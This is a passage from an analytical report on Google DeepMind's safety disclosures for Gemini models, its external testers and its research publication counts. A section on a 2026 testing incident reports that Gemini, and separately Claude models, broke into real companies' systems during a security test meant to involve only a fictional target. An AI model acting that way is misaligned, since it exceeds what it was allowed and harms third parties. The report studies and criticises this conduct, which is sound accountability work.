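These scores depend on the number of attempts, because Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50. For the June report, Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge but other models only 10 to 30, so the comparison somewhat favours the newer model.

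Readers could work this out only because Google had published the numbers. They could also spot a mistake in the May card. Its table gives Gemini an average of 0.73 on a set of AI research tasks, where 1 is a good human solution, but the text still puts the model at roughly 10 to 30 per cent of expert performance. Google had recalculated the table but apparently not updated the text.

### The outside testers

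Google mentioned third-party testers in the expanded card but did not name them or report their findings. The June report has a section on their work. Google paid independent groups from business and civil society to test the model for several weeks, using methods the groups chose themselves. They looked at cyberattacks, at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, at harm to society, and at whether the model would secretly pursue its own goals.

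Google summarised the testers' findings without giving any scores. The testers considered the model capable at cybersecurity tasks. They found its instructions on chemical and biological weapons too general to help an attacker, and judged its ability to scheme as similar to that of other models.

The groups in this programme mainly tested the version of 6 May, which came out six weeks after the public first got access. They did not test the final version. The report does not name the groups, so readers can't judge their expertise or ask them whether Google's summary is fair.

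### What Google had promised

In July 2023 Google and other AI companies agreed at the White House to voluntary commitments, set out in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023). The companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover the safety tests, including those for dangerous capabilities where publication would be responsible, the model's important limitations, its effects on society and the results of attempts to make it misbehave.

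A model is "within scope" if it is more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, such as GPT-4 and other 2023 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly stronger than those. It probably also qualifies if the frontier is taken to move as new models come out, because Google advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

In May 2024, Google signed a second set of commitments, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024). Paragraph I requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Paragraph VII requires them to be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Paragraph VIII requires them to explain how outsiders such as governments take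 part in assessing risk, "if at all".

### Did Google break its word?

The AI policy newsletter Transformer, an early critic, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and said it broke Google's promises to the US government. On 2 April Google told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). After the April card came out, a spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had broken a commitment "inaccurate".

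The April delay went against the purpose of the White House commitment, though not its exact words. Google is right that the text does not say when a report must appear, and it did eventually publish one. But the commitment's stated reason for these reports is that people should understand the capabilities and limits of the systems they use, and a report that appears after a month of use serves that purpose badly. The White House also wrote in its introduction that companies have a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, and that this includes publishing the results of safety assessments.

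Google's failure to answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had evaluated the model is harder to excuse. Paragraph VIII allows a company to involve no outsiders, but the company still has to explain that. In June, Google explained a good deal about how its outside testers worked but did not say whether any government had been involved.

Whether Google kept its promise to assess risks before deployment depends partly on when it ran the dangerous-capability tests. Google told Fortune that before the release it had completed development tests and "assurance evaluations", which are carried out by staff outside the development team, but it did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. In the April card, Google wrote that its evaluations took place "prior to release" and listed the framework tests among them. In the May revision, it removed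 that phrase and gave the framework its own section, where it wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

This suggests that Google may have released the model first and finished some dangerous-capability tests afterwards, as Bankston suspected. If so, it learned that the model had passed the cyber alert threshold only after the public had started using it. The change of wording could also be ordinary editing. Google's prediction was correct, since the model did not reach a critical level, and an assessment based on the previous model might even satisfy paragraph I, which does not require any particular test. Google could settle the question by publishing the dates of the tests.

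### "Experimental" releases

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a different explanation on 3 April, according to TIME. She said the March model was an "experimental" release, which Google makes available in a limited way to collect feedback. She said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when it launched the production version. Google planned to publish only one full technical report for each family of models, after the family became generally available.

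Waiting to publish a report makes some sense when a few hundred volunteers are trying an unfinished model, because its faults may be fixed before anyone else uses it and the report would soon be out of date. But Google offered the March model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, within days of releasing it. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack could use it just as easily whether Google called it experimental or finished.

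One report per family also leaves gaps, because safety results can change between versions. In April Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke its rules 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions about images. In May, after Google had improved its tests, the difference for the same model was 0.8 points. In the June report, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules 1.8 points more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, though Google said none of the violations was egregious. These figures show that a reader could not rely on results for one version to judge the next. They do not show a steady decline in safety, because Google had changed both the model and the tests.

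### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis. The original 60 signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Three more lawmakers have signed since. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, particularly paragraph VIII. It asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests.

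The letter is unfair to Google in one respect. It mentions only a "minimal" model card and omits the 17-page version and the June report, which had been public for about two months. Its complaint about the identity of the testers was still justified, because neither document named them.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said that Google had also given the model to the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute received the model only after its public release, so it could not have warned Google of a danger beforehand. This timing does not clearly break the Seoul commitments, which let companies decide when outside evaluation is appropriate.

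Other companies were late with safety reports too. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish one on Deep Research, its online research tool, and xAI had still not published one for Grok 4, which it released in July. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby, in London.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google had already become more careful in May 2025, when it announced that it would take extra time for safety tests before widely releasing Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison noted on his blog that Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, the same day it released the model. The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had appeared 22 days after that model's release.

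Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page also lists cards for later models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May 2026). But the page shows only when each card was last updated, so readers can't tell whether Google published a card late or revised it. The safety report for Gemini 4 Argon has more than 90 pages, compared with seven for the April 2025 card.

Google now has legal reasons to publish on time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, also commits companies to report on safety and security, but they send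 the report to the EU's AI Office and need not publish all of it. Had the California law applied in 2025, Google could have defended the delay only by arguing that an experimental release is not a deployment.

### The testing incident of 2026

In May 2026, Gemini entered the computer systems of three real companies during a security test run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. The test was supposed to involve only a fictional company. Gemini stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

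Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had been involved in such incidents, and Google was the last of the four to tell the public, about seven weeks later, as Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Google had not thought the incidents required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with the evaluator to change its tests.

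Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July and had disclosed four incidents by 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it examined why its Claude models had behaved as they did. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Although Anthropic was not an independent judge of its own models, its assessment gave outsiders an explanation they could question, whereas Adkins's statement covered only what Google did afterwards and not Gemini's behaviour.

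The White House and Seoul commitments do not specifically require companies to publicise such incidents, and Google had a good reason to warn the affected companies first. That reason probably no longer applied by September, since Irregular said it had fixed all the known problems on its side weeks earlier. In Google's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had come closest to a critical level in cyberattacks. An incident involving a later Gemini model and real companies was therefore relevant to people judging Google's safety reports, but they learned of it from a newspaper.

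## Counting what Google and DeepMind publish

In 2025, when the press reported that Google DeepMind had placed an embargo on some of its papers, the company replied that it still released hundreds a year, and public counts support this. At one large conference, Google and DeepMind together had about as many papers in 2026 as Google had announced in 2022 without counting DeepMind's, even though the field had grown a great deal. That looks like a modest decline, but a count cannot show which papers the company held back.

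### Papers at the three large conferences

Google and DeepMind usually announce a rounded number of papers before ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The table starts with Google Brain's figures for 2017. The 2022 figures come from Armato's *Google at ICLR 2022* (2022), Google Research's *Google at ICML 2022* (2022) and DeepMind (2022). The later figures come from Google Research's posts *Google at ICLR* (2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026), *Google at ICML* (2023, 2024 and 2026) and *Google at NeurIPS* (2023, 2024 and 2025), and from Google DeepMind (2024).

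| Year | ICLR | ICML | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 20 (Google Brain) | 19 (Google Brain) | 23 (Google Brain) |
| 2022 | Nearly 100 (Google) | Over 100 (Google) | 47 (DeepMind) |
| 2023 | Over 100 (Google) | Over 120 (Google) | Over 170 (Google) |
| 2024 | Over 85 (Google Research) | Over 85 (Google Research) | Over 120 (Google Research); over 100 (Google DeepMind) |
| 2025 | Over 125 (all of Google) | – | Over 175 (all of Google) |
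| 2026 | Over 95 (all of Google) | Over 130 (all of Google) | – |

Google's NeurIPS paper counts are hard to compare across years because it is not always clear which parts of the company they cover. The figures are over 170 for 2023, over 120 for 2024 and about 175 for 2025, but the 2024 figure is for Google Research, and Google DeepMind announced more than 100 papers of its own that year. The combined 2024 total could be anywhere from about 120, if Google Research's list already included all of Google DeepMind's papers, to about 220, if the two lists did not overlap. The 2025 figure could therefore be a rise or a fall.

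Comparing 2022 with 2026 is more informative. DeepMind announced its papers separately in 2022, so Google's count of nearly 100 at ICLR that year probably excluded most of DeepMind's papers. The 2026 count of over 95 includes papers from both. At ICML, the count rose from over 100 in 2022 to over 130 in 2026, but if DeepMind had as few as 30 papers there in 2022, their combined total was already over 130.

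The clearest fall is at ICLR, where Google as a whole had over 125 papers in 2025 and over 95 in 2026. Researchers submitted the 2026 papers in autumn 2025, about six months after the embargo became public, so the embargo may have held some papers back. But Google had over 175 papers at NeurIPS 2025, which had a May deadline, so the embargo had not caused an obvious collapse by then. Researchers had also moved to Gemini or left the company, and either change would reduce the number of papers even if Google approved every one.

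Jeff Dean's February 2023 rule, which held papers back until Google had used the research in a product, had no obvious effect on the totals either. Researchers had already submitted their papers to that year's ICLR and ICML. The NeurIPS deadline came after the rule, and Google had over 170 papers there.

These totals leave out journal papers, including those on AlphaFold, and preprints that never reach a conference. Preprints are hard to count by laboratory because the authors' employers often appear only in the text of the paper.

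### A larger count and a smaller share

NeurIPS accepted more than 2,900 papers in 2022 (Paper Digest, *NeurIPS 2022 Highlights*, 2022), 4,035 in 2024 (Paper Copilot, *NeurIPS 2024 Venue Overview*), and 5,290 in 2025. Monthly submissions to arXiv, which also covers physics and other sciences, roughly doubled in the two years to September 2026, when they reached 40,363 (arXiv, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, October 2026).

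Suppose a laboratory has 200 of the 4,000 papers at a conference one year and 220 of 5,500 the next. Its count has risen by 10 per cent, but its share has fallen from 5 per cent to 4, so the laboratory could accurately report growth and a critic could accurately report decline. Neither figure is evidence of secrecy, because the share could fall this way even if the laboratory published everything its researchers wrote.

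The merger can also raise the laboratory's share of conference papers. DeepMind's 47 papers were about 1.6 per cent of NeurIPS 2022, and Google DeepMind's 100 or so were about 2.5 per cent of NeurIPS 2024. The laboratory absorbed Google Brain between the two conferences, so the increase doesn't show that its researchers were publishing more.

For all of Google, the share was about 3.3 per cent at NeurIPS 2025 and 2 per cent at ICML 2026, where the organisers accepted more than 6,500 papers, according to Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026). These two figures do not show a trend because they come from different conferences. Identifying a trend would require combined figures for Google and DeepMind from the same conference over several years.

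### Whose paper is it?

Of DeepMind's 47 papers at NeurIPS 2022, 35 had outside collaborators. The usual method credits one full paper to each institution involved, so the totals in a ranking add up to more than the actual number of papers. A laboratory can also raise its count by working with more universities, even if its own staff do no more research. The alternative is to split the credit. If three of a paper's authors work at DeepMind and one at Oxford, DeepMind gets 0.75 of a paper and Oxford gets 0.25.

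Google's list for NeurIPS 2025 names some papers twice, once as a talk and once as a poster, so counting entries gives too high a total. It also marks authors who did the work while at Google, so a laboratory can still receive credit for work by people who have since left.

An employer's name can also be left off a paper. In *Must read*, Zavrel (2023) ranks *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as the fourth most-cited AI paper of 2021, with 1,266 citations, and lists its affiliations as the University of Washington, Black in AI and "The Aether". Google had told its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it, so it got no credit for a paper its staff helped to write.

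A better count would take affiliations from the papers themselves. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) did this for every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, mainly to find which cities lead in AI. Repeating this count for each year since 2015, with Google and DeepMind treated as one company throughout, would stop the merger from distorting the result.

### The most-cited papers

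Citations give some idea of DeepMind's influence, which its paper counts understate. Zavrel runs Zeta Alpha, a company that makes search software for research papers. He listed the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year from 2020 to 2022. Google had the most over the three years, followed by Meta, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. DeepMind came fifth, though it was outside the top 20 by total number of papers.

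Zeta Alpha collected candidate papers from its own platform and from Semantic Scholar, another search engine, then ranked them by their citations on Google Scholar. It used GPT-3 to extract the authors' affiliations and checked them by hand. Zeta Alpha published its 2022 list in March 2023, so a paper from December 2022 had only about three months to attract citations. Five days later it added two papers it had missed, one with just 44 citations. A paper's place near the bottom of such a list depends heavily on the month it came out.

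The figures for DeepMind in 2022 also conflict. Smith, citing Zeta Alpha, says DeepMind produced 12 per cent of that year's most-cited papers, behind only Google and Meta. But Zeta Alpha's own follow-up, *Analyzing the homerun year for LLMs* (Parisot and Zavrel, 2024), lists six DeepMind papers in the top 100. The 12 per cent may be a share of citations, since DeepMind's paper on the AlphaFold database alone had 1,372, the most of any paper that year. Or Zeta Alpha may have revised its list as citations accumulated. Without knowing which, we can't treat 12 and 6 per cent as measurements of the same thing.

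Parisot and Zavrel report that Google's number of papers in the top 100 fell by 59 per cent in 2023 and that Google lost first place. The merger should have raised the number, because DeepMind's papers now counted towards it. The fall came in the year when Dean announced his rule. It is therefore the best numerical evidence that Google's published research had become less influential.

But Meta's number fell by 44 per cent in the same year, even though Meta was releasing its models freely. Its papers took the first three places, and the top two introduced its Llama language models, whose weights other researchers could download. Of the 100 papers, 83 were about language models. Google may have lost ground because outsiders could not use its best models, even those it had published papers about.

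Citations do not measure openness either. OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method from its report on GPT-4, which still came fourth with 3,384 citations. People cite a paper about a famous product even when they learn little from it about how the product works.

Stanford HAI's ranking of papers from 2024 is the newest. Google had seven of the 100 most-cited papers, tied for first with Stanford University. The number written entirely by industry researchers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, so at least one of Google's seven had an author from outside industry. This ranking uses a different database, OpenAlex, and a program that identifies which papers are about AI, so Google's return to the top could be due to the change in method. The drop in industry-only papers is better evidence of a real change because Stanford HAI measured it the same way each year, but it covers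 the whole industry, not just Google.

### Nearly 500, 161 and "hundreds"

The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Google's researchers had produced nearly 500 studies since 2019, citing Google Research's website. Fox Business reported the figure as "several hundred studies". The Post's figure cannot cover all of Google's AI research, because Google announced more than 390 papers at the three large conferences in 2023 alone. It probably comes from one category on the website or from an incomplete list.

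Fox Business also counted 161 papers in OpenAI's online archive, going back to 2016, or more than 20 a year. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* gives OpenAI about 12 a year. Both figures can be right, because the archive includes any paper the company chose to list, whereas the study counted only generative AI papers and divided the credit for joint papers.

The figure of "hundreds of papers a year" for Google DeepMind is plausible, since the lab had more than 100 at NeurIPS 2024 alone. Google's figure of 279 papers for 2011 covers the whole company and every branch of computing, so it is not a useful starting point for a trend.

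### What a total cannot show

Suppose that 20 of the invented laboratory's 200 papers in the first year explain how to train a better language model, but only five of its 220 papers in the second year do. The laboratory has become much more secretive about the subject its competitors care about most, even though it published more papers overall. Google DeepMind publishes hundreds of papers a year, and a similar change could go unnoticed in that total.

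An embargo is even harder to detect from publication counts than a refusal to publish. Suppose a laboratory finishes 20 papers a month and begins to delay five of each month's papers by six months. It publishes 15 a month for half a year, 30 fewer than usual in total. In the seventh month the first delayed papers come out, and the total returns to 20 a month for as long as the policy lasts. After the first year, the annual count is the same as it would be without an embargo.

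Counting the papers on training language models would be more useful than counting all papers. Google's alphabetical list for ICML 2026 has about 115 papers with titles from A to S, excluding those it lists as talks. Judging by the titles, about ten concern training language models, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Many of the others are about theory, privacy, images or robots. Titles are a crude guide, and a share of one in 11 or 12 is not evidence of a decline without the same count for earlier years and other companies. But the count takes an afternoon, and repeating it for each conference since 2017 would test the claim about strategic papers far better than a total would.

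Individual papers are enough to show that Google kept publishing such work. At NeurIPS 2024, Google DeepMind presented JEST, a method for choosing training examples that needed up to 13 times fewer rounds of training and a tenth of the computation. It also presented work on how large a model should be for a fixed computing budget, which it had also studied with Chinchilla, its influential 2022 model. A year later, after the embargo became public, Google's list included *DataRater*, a paper co-written by Jeff Dean on learning to select training data.

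A competitor could use all of this, but outsiders cannot tell whether these were Google's best methods or ones it had tried and rejected for Gemini.

### Measuring delay and release

The delay between a model's release and its safety documents is easy to measure because both dates are public. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the late documents for Gemini 2.5 as one sign of a wider decline. Google had shortened the delay by the time it released Gemini 3 Pro.

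Only the company knows when its researchers finished a paper, but an outsider could count the months between the release of the newest language model the paper tests and the paper's publication. Across several hundred papers, a six-month embargo should increase the average gap for Google DeepMind's work on generative AI, but not for Google's other papers or for a rival's.

The release of code and weights is another measure that does not depend on volume. Google's record is mixed. It offers Gemma's weights for download, provides AlphaFold 3's on request and does not release Gemini's. Stanford HAI reports that Google and Meta used to be the main developers of the models people downloaded from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, but now account for a fairly small share. This share, too, can fall simply because others have grown, and uploads to the site more than tripled between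 2023 and 2025.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The researchers choose one main model from each company and ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what the company has made public, giving one point for each yes. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

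| Edition | Companies | Average score | Google's score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 40 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 47 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 41 | Reports by seven companies; research by the index team for six |

Google's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose by seven points and then fell by six, but both changes are partly due to the method. In 2023 the team looked only for information that was already public. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports scores from 12 to 54. Six months later, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues used the same questions but asked companies to submit reports. Companies could earn points for information they first disclosed in those reports, and on average they revealed new information on nearly 17 questions.

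In 2025 the team changed many of the questions and made some harder to satisfy, so a company that disclosed as much as before could lose points. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the aim was to reward only useful disclosures. Google's drop was small compared with those of OpenAI (14 points), Meta (29) and the French company Mistral (37). Among the six companies in all three editions, Google ranked third in both 2023 and 2025. By this measure, Google did not become unusually secretive, though it was never very open.

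Google's score may slightly overstate its transparency. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google wrote its own report on Gemini 2.5, while the index team had to compile Anthropic's. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher, partly because they put in more effort. One of the index's lead authors took a job at Google in October 2025, but the team had finalised the scores by then and a colleague reviewed his work.

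The scores for each group of questions are more informative than the total. Google got no points on the four questions about basic model information. One is whether the company has disclosed all the basic properties of the model, including its size, its architecture and the kinds of input it accepts. For Gemini 2.5, Google publishes the inputs and some of the architecture but not the size. Because the question gives no partial credit, Google scores zero on it, the same as a company that publishes nothing. Google did give the size in older papers, such as the one on its PaLM language model.

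Amazon, OpenAI, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI also scored zero in this group, as Google did. IBM's overall score of 95, the highest in any edition, shows that a large company can answer nearly all the questions. However, IBM is not competing to build the most powerful model, so it would lose less by disclosing its methods.

The index covers only what a company says about one finished model, so it cannot detect an embargo on research papers. If Google DeepMind withheld a paper on a new training method for six months, or permanently, it might not lose any points.
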